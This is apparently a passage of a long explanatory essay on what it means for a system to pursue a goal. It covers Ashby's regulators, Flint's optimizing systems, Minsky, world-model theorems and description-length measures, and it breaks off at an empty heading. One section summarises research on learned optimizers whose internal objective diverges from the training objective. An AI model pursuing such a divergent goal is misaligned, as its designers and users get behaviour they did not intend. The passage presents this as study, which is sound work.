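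Defining goal pursuit by course correction is also difficult when a system never reaches its goal. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat reaches nothing and corrects nothing, so its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse no better than many others. Asking what the cat *would* do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle the matter, because it would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it might abandon the mouse if its owner offered it salmon. Tugby shows that such interference is hard to exclude, since it is impossible to list every obstacle in advance, and "the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it" is trivially true. Tugby therefore explores the idea that having a goal is a real property that explains a system's responses rather than consisting of them.

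### Ashby's regulator

Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, described regulation in a way that makes it look much more like computing. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats a regulator as something that matches a response to each disturbance. The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, and regulation succeeds if the outcome is always acceptable.

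Suppose that a room starts the day at 20 degrees. The weather will lower the temperature by 2 degrees, leave it alone or raise it by 2 degrees. A machine can cool the room by 2 degrees, do nothing or heat it by 2 degrees. The table gives the temperature at the end of the day:

| Weather | Cool | Do nothing | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (−2) | 16 | 18 | **20** |
| Mild (0) | 18 | **20** | 22 |
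| Hot (+2) | **20** | 22 | 24 |

If the goal is exactly 20 degrees whatever the weather, the regulator must heat on cold days, do nothing on mild days and cool on hot days. No other function from weather to responses works, because 20 appears only once in each row.

Suppose the regulator has only two of the three responses. Each column contains 20 only once, so each response produces 20 degrees in only one kind of weather, and two responses can do so in at most two kinds. Without cooling, for example, the regulator can do no better than 20 degrees on cold and mild days and 22 on hot ones, however it is programmed.

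Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose there are *D* disturbances and *N* responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then at most *N* disturbances can share an outcome, so

number of outcomes ≥ *D* / *N*.

With three disturbances and two responses, this is 3/2, so there must be at least two outcomes. The assumption about different outcomes matters because in a deep cellar, where the weather makes no difference, the temperature would stay the same without any regulator. A looser goal also needs less variety. If anything from 18 to 22 degrees were acceptable, the machine could meet the goal all year without doing anything.

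This is the best case so far for saying that achieving a goal is computing a function. The regulator overcomes disturbances, as Nagel required, and it only has to compute the right mapping to do so. In the notation of the earlier derivation, the table is *T* and the mapping is *p*. But the problem of the broken boiler remains, because the mapping is right only for this table. If an electrician swaps the wires for heating and cooling, the same function leaves the room at 16 degrees on cold days and 24 on hot ones.

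### Does feedback add anything to the mapping?

A regulator could follow the table without feedback, by reading a weather forecast each morning. Like the snake, it would get its information before it acts. A regulator with feedback measures the room's temperature instead. What it does next is still a function of the temperatures it has measured so far, but feedback changes which disturbances a simple function can handle.

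Suppose someone opens a window for a few minutes on a mild day and the room drops to 16 degrees. The forecast regulator does nothing, because its table assigns no response to mild days. A feedback regulator that removes half of the error each hour brings the room to 18 degrees, then 19, then 19.5. It would respond the same way to a broken pane or a delivery of ice, without anyone having to list these causes in advance. It still needs a powerful enough heater, so Ashby's limit applies to it too.

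Feedback has a cost, which is that the regulator can't respond until something has already gone wrong. Suppose the window stays open and the room loses a degree every hour. If *e* is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, the error an hour later is

*e*/2 + 1.

The error starts at zero, grows to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off at 2, so the room settles at 18 degrees. The regulator keeps heating only because the error is still there. Ashby pointed out that this is why a regulator controlled by error cannot be perfect. A regulator with information about the window could add the missing degree each hour and hold the room at exactly 20.

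Course correction isn't always the best way to achieve a goal, and someone who plans perfectly doesn't need it. It matters because few systems anticipate everything that could go wrong.

Feedback gives another reason to doubt that computing a function is the same as pursuing a goal. Suppose an engineer takes a thermostat to a laboratory and feeds it a recording of the temperatures from a room it used to control. It computes the same function and gives the same outputs as it did in the room, but those outputs no longer affect its inputs through the boiler and the room, so it isn't correcting anything. Anyone who thinks that pursuing a goal requires feedback should therefore attribute the goal to the thermostat in its surroundings, not to the function alone.

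### Changing the estimate midway

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint makes course correction part of the definition of an *optimizing system*. This is a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad range of states (its basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. For example, if someone removes a few walls at night from a house under construction, the builders put in new ones the next day. The system here is the builders, the materials and the site together. Flint doesn't expect to find one part that is "doing" the optimizing, any more than we could say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

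A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Neither is a bottle cap, although it keeps water in a bottle, because water that gets out doesn't tend to return. But a ball in a valley does qualify, a result that Flint accepts and that Nagel and Bedau tried to avoid. Flint sees only a difference of degree between the ball alone and a ball moved by a robot. A barrier stops the ball alone, whereas a robot moving the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it.

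Flint's main example of a computation is a program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts with an estimate *x* and tries to make (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. This expression is zero when *x*² is 2, and its slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At each step the program moves the estimate a little way downhill:

new *x* = *x* − step size × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001. With a step size of 0.05, it takes only a few steps to get close to the answer. In the second row below, someone overwrites the estimate with 2 after the second step:

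| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 1.200 | 1.334 | 1.393 | 1.410 | 1.413 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Disturbed | 1 | 1.200 | 1.334 → 2 | 1.200 | 1.334 | 1.393 | 1.410 | 1.413 | 1.414 |

The interference adds two steps but doesn't change the answer. In most programs, though, overwriting a variable during a run may cause a crash or a wrong result.

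The code's basin doesn't include every number, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. At zero the slope is also zero, so the program stops there. A small negative estimate leads to −1.414, which also gives 2 when squared but isn't the answer the user wanted. If the first estimate is 100, the next is about −3,899, and the errors keep growing, as they did for the machine that oversteered towards the light.

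A lookup table that stores the answer, 1.414213562, gives the same output as Flint's program for the same question, to as many digits as the table holds. But if someone overwrites the stored number with 2, the table will print 2 every time. The program corrects its course and the table doesn't, although they compute the same function. Ordinary sorting methods can differ in the same way. A program might sort 4, 1, 3, 2 by sorting each half and merging the results. If someone swaps the 1 and the 4 once the halves are 1, 4 and 2, 3, the program produces 2, 3, 4, 1, because the merging step assumes that each half is in order. A slower program, which goes through the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until a whole pass needs no swaps, would usually recover from the same interference.

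These examples are strong evidence against the identity claim for anyone who accepts Flint's definition, because the function alone doesn't determine whether a system is an optimizing system. A lookup table can still be part of such a system. A thermostat's policy is little more than a short table, but the thermostat applies it again after every change in the room, and the square root program applies one fixed rule to whatever number is in memory. The important feature of both is that the current state affects the next step.

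A critical review published with Flint's essay notes that the definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor, and argues that it leaves out what is most important about agents: they also learn, and can steer many different worlds towards their goal without knowing in advance which one they are in. The square root program cannot do this. It can recover from a changed estimate but not from a change to its own formula. If someone replaces the 2 with a 3, it finds the square root of 3 just as reliably.

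### Finding an answer and guiding a process

The square root program and the thermostat both reduce an error step by step. The program's intermediate estimates can be wrong without doing harm if the final answer is right, whereas a cold bedroom at three in the morning is a bad outcome even if the room is warm by breakfast.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try out possibilities, find out how good each one is and keep the best. For example, a program that designs a bridge might test thousands of designs in simulation before it outputs one, and only that one counts. A *control* process acts in the world and can take only one path through it. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns are possible later. By this distinction, the square root program belongs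 with selection and the thermostat with control.

Computing a function resembles selection in that the usual specification requires only the final output to be right. This is probably another reason why a correct program looks so much like a successful agent. In control, the specification has to cover the whole path, such as the temperature at every hour of the night. This is still a specification, so the descriptive claim still holds, but a system needs more than the right final state to meet the specification.

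Demski considers several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact and isn't satisfied with any. Perfect information doesn't turn control into selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still has only one room to heat. Control also can't be defined by whether earlier choices change later options. A gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, but Demski counts this as control because each pull costs money. Evolution is selection, although it never produces a final answer and each generation has to survive. Demski suspects that the distinction may separate ways of analysing systems more than the systems themselves. A chess program, for example, fits both descriptions, because it compares many possible moves and discards most of them, but in a real game it has to play one and can't take it back.

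## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

A chess program usually compares many possible moves before it plays one. In principle, another program could play the same moves by looking up each position in an enormous table. The two programs would compute the same function, but it isn't obvious that both would be trying to win.

A smaller example is easier to work with. Five rooms form a ring, numbered 1 to 5 clockwise, with a door between each pair of neighbours. A charger stands in room 1, and two robots have to get to it. The first, the planner, stores a map and the number of the charger's room, and works out the shortest route before every move. The second stores only this table:

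| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Stay | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Clockwise |

Both robots make the same move in every room, so they have the same policy. But if the charger moves to room 3, the planner's owner has to change one number, while the table robot's owner has to rewrite all five entries. If someone locks the door between rooms 1 and 2 and marks this on the planner's map, the planner takes the long way round from room 2, but the table robot keeps pushing against the locked door.

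### Minsky's difference-engines

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that having a goal requires a description of the "desired" situation. *Difference-Engines*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes a kind of machine that Newell, Shaw and Simon first studied in the late 1950s. The machine contains such a description. Differences between it and the actual situation activate parts of the machine, and each part acts to reduce the difference that activated it.

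The next section of the book, *Intentions*, explains why Minsky requires a description. He argues that persistence is not enough to show that a system wants something. His example is Builder, a program that stacks blocks and rebuilds its tower if you knock it down. Builder seems to want a tower, but it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, and even a ball rolling down a slope seems to find its way round obstacles. Minsky says we would have to find something like an image or description of a tower inside Builder before agreeing that it wants one. *Intentions and Goals*, from his later book *The Emotion Machine*, keeps this requirement.

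The planner represents its goal, because it stores the number of the charger's room. The table robot is harder to classify. It has no separate entry for its destination, but "Stay" appears only under room 1, so a reader can work out from the table where the robot is going. *Selection vs Control* points out that real thermostats explicitly represent the target temperature, but that a system with many sensors and responses might have no single part that does. Plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats, also have no apparent internal target.

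Minsky did not think the requirement could tell us which machines *really* want things. The eighteenth-century physicist d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine that tries to reduce its own energy. Minsky therefore called the question futile and wrote that "words should be our servants, not our masters". On this view, we should describe a system in terms of goals when that is simpler than describing its machinery. The requirement is therefore less strict than it first appears, since the ball contains no description of anything.

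### The bottle cap

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) are stricter in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is *optimized* to do, from its goal, which is what it *optimizes* for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did, by considering possible tools and picking one that worked. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour.

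The definition has an odd consequence for sorting. A program that sorts a list by trying one arrangement after another until it finds one in order qualifies as an optimiser, because it searches through possible outputs and explicitly tests them for success. A program that sorts by merging halves doesn't qualify, because it never considers an alternative arrangement. Yet people would actually use the merging program, which has a purpose but no goal under this definition. The program with a goal is nearly useless, because even ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements.

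Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in machine learning, where a training process searches for a neural network that does well on some task. That network might itself run a search, with a different objective from the one used in training. In their example, a training process rewards a system for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that looks for doors and a system that looks for red things score equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the first goes to the doors and the second to the red objects.

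This is a good reason to care about what is inside a system, but it doesn't show that search is what matters. A network with a simple learned rule, "move towards red", would make the same mistake. Hubinger and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Demski objects that the definition leaves out too much. A guided missile may track its target's position and steer by a formula without comparing alternatives, and Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents well before they search.

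### Same behaviour, different machinery

Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) explains the difference by comparing two kinds of finite automaton. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next input symbol determine a single next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts an input if at least one path through them ends in an accepting state. Any nondeterministic automaton can be converted into a deterministic one that accepts the same inputs, but the deterministic version may have to be much larger.

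Suppose an automaton should accept strings of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 states. Whenever it reads a 1, one of its paths treats that 1 as the tenth from the end and counts the nine symbols that should follow. A deterministic automaton has only one path, so it must track the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

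Xu calls a machine *behaviourally* nondeterministic if the nondeterministic description of what it does is simpler, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its inner workings have that form. A deterministic automaton that imitates a nondeterministic one is behaviourally but not mechanistically nondeterministic. Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps us predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. The planner can be separated this way, unlike the table robot.

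The analogy also shows how a device's size can be evidence of how it works. Suppose the ring has 20 rooms and the target can be any set of one or more rooms. There are 1,048,575 such targets, and a table with a move for each target in each room would have almost 21 million entries. A small device that handles every target correctly can't be storing that table entry by entry, so it must use the building's layout, although it might do so with a formula for the shorter way round rather than by searching.

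Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) applies a related distinction to machine learning. A *direct* optimiser computes the best action afresh in each situation, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. An *amortised* optimiser learns a rule from many examples of good solutions and then only has to evaluate the rule. It is called amortised because the work of learning is spread over all the later uses. According to Millidge, a direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortised one has to see millions of games but can then choose each move with little computation.

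Many systems combine learned rules with search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned rules to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and then searched. According to Millidge, people seem to do both too, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. If only direct optimisers had goals, someone driving to work would lose the goal of getting there as soon as the route became a habit. This is a good reason not to make search a condition of having a goal.

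Behaviourists reply more generally that systems that behave alike deserve the same description. A comment published with Xu's essay makes this point about two programs that solve mazes, one by good rules of thumb and the other by systematic search. The programs would probably behave differently in some mazes, even if they behaved alike in every maze tested. But if they behaved alike in all situations, according to the comment, the difference inside them would be irrelevant.

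The reply works best when the inputs include everything that might change. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe how psychologists distinguish goals from habits. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. If it keeps going there, its behaviour was probably a habit. The rat senses the change, so a behaviourist can accept this test without looking inside the rat.

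The two robots are different because the charger's location isn't an input to either of them. Their behaviour will differ only if someone opens them up and changes what they store. The behaviourist is right that the difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will do in an unchanged building, but it matters to the owners, who may want the robots to do something else later.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that many different algorithms could direct a mouse towards cheese, so there may be no single internal pattern to look for. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse. The mouse's surroundings help to determine what the goal is, so the mouse can be directed towards something without having a complete representation of it.

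### Goals that combine

A separate representation of a goal clearly provides flexibility. Abel and Ho emphasise that goals can combine with each other and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals by training more gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they can add it to their routine.

Behaviours don't combine as well as goals do. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big cheese and a small pink one. The best routes for these two goals bend in opposite directions. If we averaged the routes, the rat might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combined the goals first and then looked for a route, the rat would collect all three.

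What a stored goal can specify depends on the language it is written in. Reinforcement learning usually represents a goal as a reward, a number given at each step, and trains the system to maximize the total. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward can reproduce if it depends only on the current step.

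For example, suppose a guard passes through two gates in turn and must use the same hand signal, A or B, at both. AA and BB are acceptable, and AB and BA are not. If each signal earns a fixed reward at each gate, then

value of AA + value of BB = value of AB + value of BA,

because both sides add up the same four rewards. AA and BB therefore can't both be worth more than both of the others. The rule is easy to state in English and easy to put in a table, but this reward language can't express it.

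### Making the goal an input

A *goal-conditioned policy* receives the goal as one of its inputs. For the ring, it would take the current room and the target room, and its table would have five rows with five moves each. It still computes a function, from pairs of rooms to moves, but users can now change the goal without opening the machine, so the behaviourist has more to observe.

Liron Shapira, a campaigner for pausing AI development, has taken this idea to its limit with the concept of "goal-completeness". A goal-complete AI would accept any goal as input and output actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Shapira bases the concept on the universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. Early arcade games such as Breakout had custom circuits, but designers later put general-purpose chips in everything from games to toothbrushes and changed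 only the software. Shapira expects AI to shift similarly from systems built for one task to systems that can pursue any goal. Shapira regards humans as goal-complete already, because they can make useful plans for a very wide range of goals.

Critics replied with the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible functions from a finite set of options to scores. For example, if each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all eight possibilities are equally likely, opening any two boxes reveals at least one prize in six of the eight cases. The critics inferred that a generator of random actions does as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all goals.

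This doesn't follow if the goal is an input. The theorem is about searchers who can learn an option's score only by trying it. Suppose instead that one action is certain to produce outcome X and another is certain to produce Y. There are four possible goals: neither outcome counts as success, only X does, only Y does, or both do. A policy that receives the goal and knows what the actions do can succeed for three of the four, while tossing a coin succeeds for two on average, so the policy has an advantage even when averaged over all goals.

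The critics argue more convincingly that most goals one could write down are unachievable. A goal might specify the position of every atom in the universe, and a person, a monkey and a random generator would all fail. The reply is that the goals people care about are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Shapira adds that we call computers universal even though no real computer could produce most of the outputs that are possible in theory.

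The word "effectively" poses a harder problem for the analogy. A machine that tries actions at random will eventually achieve many goals, and Shapira accepts that at some point this stops being an interesting case of goal-completeness. A universal Turing machine either reproduces another machine's output or doesn't, but success at a goal comes in degrees and depends on the surroundings. Goal-completeness therefore needs a standard of success and a definite set of goals.

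### Success at many goals requires a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supply both and prove that a system meeting their standard must carry information about its environment. The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state and never chooses at random.

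A simple goal is to be in one of certain states, or to take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and the theorem also allows choices between lists. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, with the first two tasks in either order. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest list, which is three for this robot.

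The *failure rate*, *δ*, compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × best possible chance.

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the agent being judged must succeed at least 72% of the time. The comparison is fair to agents in difficult environments because it doesn't require them to succeed where no agent could.

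Now let *q* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that an observer can work out an estimate *q̂* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|*q̂* − *q*| ≤ √( 2*q*(1 − *q*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

When *q* is 1/2, the bounds are as follows:

| Goal depth | *δ* = 0 | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
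| 101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

We can still estimate *q* quite accurately from an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, if the goals are deep enough. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks even faster than the table suggests. But the agent may contain little information about rare events. If *q* is 0.01, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than *q* itself, so the estimate could be zero.

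The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose an old boiler lights on 30% of presses of its ignition button and then goes out again. The agent gets this goal: *either* press the button first, and then have the boiler light at most *k* times in ten attempts, *or* wait first, and then have it light more than *k* times in ten attempts. (The first action only registers the choice and isn't one of the ten attempts.) The chances are:

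| *k* | At most *k* lightings | More than *k* lightings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Press |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Press |

As *k* increases, the best possible agent switches from waiting to pressing at *k* = 3. An observer who sees only the first actions can therefore estimate the probability as 3/10, without seeing the boiler. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could also press at *k* = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617, and the estimate would then be 2/10. More attempts make the estimate more precise. Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two steps (getting to the right state and action, then getting the outcome) and the first action adds one.

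The observer can repeat this for every state, action and next state to reconstruct the whole environment. For this to work, the agent only has to be good at a small set of choices like these, not at every goal of depth *n*.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error of the reconstructed model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

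This result is stronger than an older one from cybernetics. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that their theorem shows only that a certain kind of regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be the same action in every state. For example, a heater that is always on has such a policy, but it would hardly count as a model of the weather.

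### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. Random choices can hide what an agent knows, so the estimates are less accurate and the result requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every such choice would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the boiler.

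The second assumption is that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes shows that the result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action as often as it needs to. It needs knowledge only for the first action, when it has to choose the more likely half of the goal.

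The result depends on stating goals in terms of the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals were about what the agent observes, and everything looked the same to it, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

Cifuentes also found that a simpler set of choices is enough for agents that don't choose at random. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the boiler, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so they are more likely than a single success, at 0.3. Four in a row are less likely, at 0.240. From an optimal agent's two choices, an observer can work out that the boiler lights between about 28% and 32% of the time.

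### Why the theorem is silent about a single function

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. They don't prove that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any particular part of the agent stores it, and they are careful not to conclude that capable agents must plan with an internal model. A huge table with a row for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store a goal either, because the user supplies it.

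The ring of rooms shows why having many goals matters. Suppose someone locks the door between rooms 3 and 4. The table for reaching room 1 stays the same, because no shortest route to room 1 uses that door. An observer who has only that table can't tell whether the door is open. But the best move from room 4 to reach room 3 is anticlockwise if the door is open and clockwise if it is locked. A robot that can reach either room efficiently must therefore have moves that fit the actual building.

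A policy for one goal can still carry some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy that is optimal for a fixed reward contains *N* log₂ *m* bits of this information, where *N* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, if the observer starts by treating all environments as equally likely. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too little to determine the 1,900 independent probabilities that define such an environment. The observer also has to know that the policy is optimal and which reward it is optimal for.

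Some agents aren't told their task and have to discover it from experience. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Richens and colleagues' method of changing the goal and watching the policy doesn't work for these agents. Any information about the world must then be in the agent's memory of what has happened.

The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always sorts lists in the same way, because it has no goal input to vary and no sequence of goals to achieve in an uncertain environment. Adding an input that selects the task isn't enough to make the theorem apply. Many sorting programs let the user choose between sorting by name and by date, and a calculator has separate keys for adding and multiplying, but each of these tasks is finished as soon as the output appears.

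Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can infer any limits on an individual transition probability from its policy. To make the boiler light on the next step, an agent only needs to know whether pressing the button is more likely to work than waiting. It could choose correctly every time without knowing whether the boiler lights on 30% of presses or 90%.

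## Can we measure whether a system is better described by a goal?

We can find some goal for every deterministic system, so we learn little by finding one. It is more useful to ask whether a goal describes a system better than its mechanism does. A better description might be shorter or predict more. Researchers have developed numerical measures of both and tried them on simulated mice, robots on grids and language models.

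### Purpose as the simpler description

Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances we can take to predict what a system will do. For a chess computer, the physical stance means working out how currents flow through the circuits. The design stance means reading the program and assuming it runs as written. The intentional stance means assuming the computer wants to win, and expecting it to take any queen you leave undefended. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

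*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves. The network plays Go well without search, reacting only to the current position. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this standard, a system can be better described by a goal even if it doesn't plan.

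The computer scientist Richard Sutton reached a similar view, starting from a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This makes computing only one part of achieving goals, which counts against the claim that they are the same, but it doesn't explain what achieving a goal is. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, adds that we should count a system as achieving goals when it is more useful to think about its outcomes than about its mechanisms. Someone who lives with a thermostat thinks about the outcome, a warm room, but to someone repairing it, who thinks about the mechanism, it no longer seems to have a goal. So for Sutton, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer.

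Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, comes closer than most writers to treating a computation as a purpose. He studies cellular automata, such as a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black, so one black cell grows into a solid black band. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. One black cell grows into a pattern so irregular that people use it to generate random-looking sequences.

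Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, writes that we can view rule 30 as "achieving the purpose of performing a fairly sophisticated computation", but that we could equally well describe only the mechanism. Saying that rule 30's purpose is to perform the computation it performs adds nothing to a description of the mechanism. Saying that rule 30 is for producing random-looking numbers is more informative, but that purpose belongs to the people who want the numbers.

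According to Wolfram, people tend to describe a system by its purpose when that seems simpler than describing its mechanism, even for physical systems that minimise their energy. One possible test of a supposed purpose is whether the system does much else. The cellular automata rule 254 and rule 30 both produce a steadily widening pattern, but rule 254 does almost nothing else, so it is easier to believe someone designed it for that. The test works badly on ordinary machines, because they are rarely the simplest ones that could do the job. Simplicity also depends on what the observer knows. The digits of π have a short description in traditional mathematics, but Wolfram thinks an observer without that mathematics would probably not see producing them as a meaningful purpose.

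### A robot in a maze

Suppose a maze has 100 cells, with exactly one route between any two of them. A robot can move in four directions and stops when it reaches its destination. Two bits are enough to pick one of four moves, so a table with a move for every cell takes

100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits.

If the robot always takes the route to one particular cell, an observer can name that cell instead, which takes

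log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits,

or seven whole bits. When a device had to say which numbers are prime, naming the goal took as many bits as writing the table. Here the goal is far shorter, because there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible tables and only 100 destinations. A table filled in at random would have less than one chance in 10⁵⁷ of leading to the same cell from everywhere.

But the seven bits aren't the whole cost. To work out the robot's moves from its destination, the observer also needs a map and a planner, which is a program that finds routes. Suppose the observer already has the map and the planner takes 2,000 bits. For this one maze, the table is much the shorter description. But the same planner works for other mazes. For *n* mazes of this size, the two descriptions take

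200*n* bits for the tables, and 2,000 + 7*n* bits for the planner and the destinations.

The tables are shorter for up to 10 mazes, and the goals plus the planner are shorter for 11 or more. The goal plus the planner would also be shorter than the table for a single maze with a little over 1,000 cells.

Mistakes make the goal description longer. If the robot sometimes turns the wrong way, the observer can name the destination and then list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 6.6 bits to identify the cell and 1.6 bits to identify which of the three wrong moves the robot makes there. Three mistakes add about 25 bits, so the goal is still a good description. With 24 mistakes, the destination and the exceptions take 204 bits, and the table is shorter even if we don't count the bits needed to describe the planner.

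### The telos margin

The online essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a general measure based on this idea. It begins with a common saying that humans are not "utility optimizers" but "adaptation executors". In other words, evolution gave people a collection of habits that worked, not one goal to maximise. A utility function gives a score to each possible history of a system's inputs and outputs, with higher scores for better histories. For any behaviour there is a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the essay looks for the difference in how simple the two descriptions are:

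telos margin = *B* + *C* − (*U* + *S*).

*B* is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. *U* is the length of a utility function for which the behaviour is optimal, and *S* is the number of bits it takes to pick out the behaviour from all those that are optimal for that function. We choose the function that makes *U* + *S* as small as possible. *C* is the fixed number of bits it takes to turn a behaviour into a utility function that rewards it.

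*S* corrects for the utility function that is always zero, which is very short and fits everything. Every table in the maze is optimal for this function, so if we treat all tables as equally complex, picking out the robot's table takes *S* = 200 bits, which cancels *B*. For a robot with a destination, *U* is about 7 bits and *S* is zero, so the margin is about 193 bits plus *C*.

The essay's example of a huge margin is an imaginary AI that does whatever will produce the most paperclips, because its behaviour would be very complicated but its goal very simple. A pocket calculator has almost no margin, because the goal of giving the right answer to every calculation is as complicated as the calculator's behaviour. If this is right, a calculator computes well, but describing it by a goal adds almost nothing.

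The essay places humans somewhere in the middle, but its argument is weak. Its definition requires the behaviour to be optimal for the utility function. If a chess player wants to win but makes blunders, the function has to reward the blunders too, which makes it longer. So a small margin could mean people have simple goals and pursue them badly. Nobody can calculate the margin to check, because no general method finds the shortest program for a behaviour.

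In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that some behaviour fits no utility function. Suppose an agent always goes from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If it prefers each state to the one before, it must prefer A to A. The author replied that a utility function could score whole histories, and so reward going round in a circle. This answers the objection, but "go round in a circle" is the mechanism written as a goal, so the margin would be close to zero.

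### The agents-and-devices test

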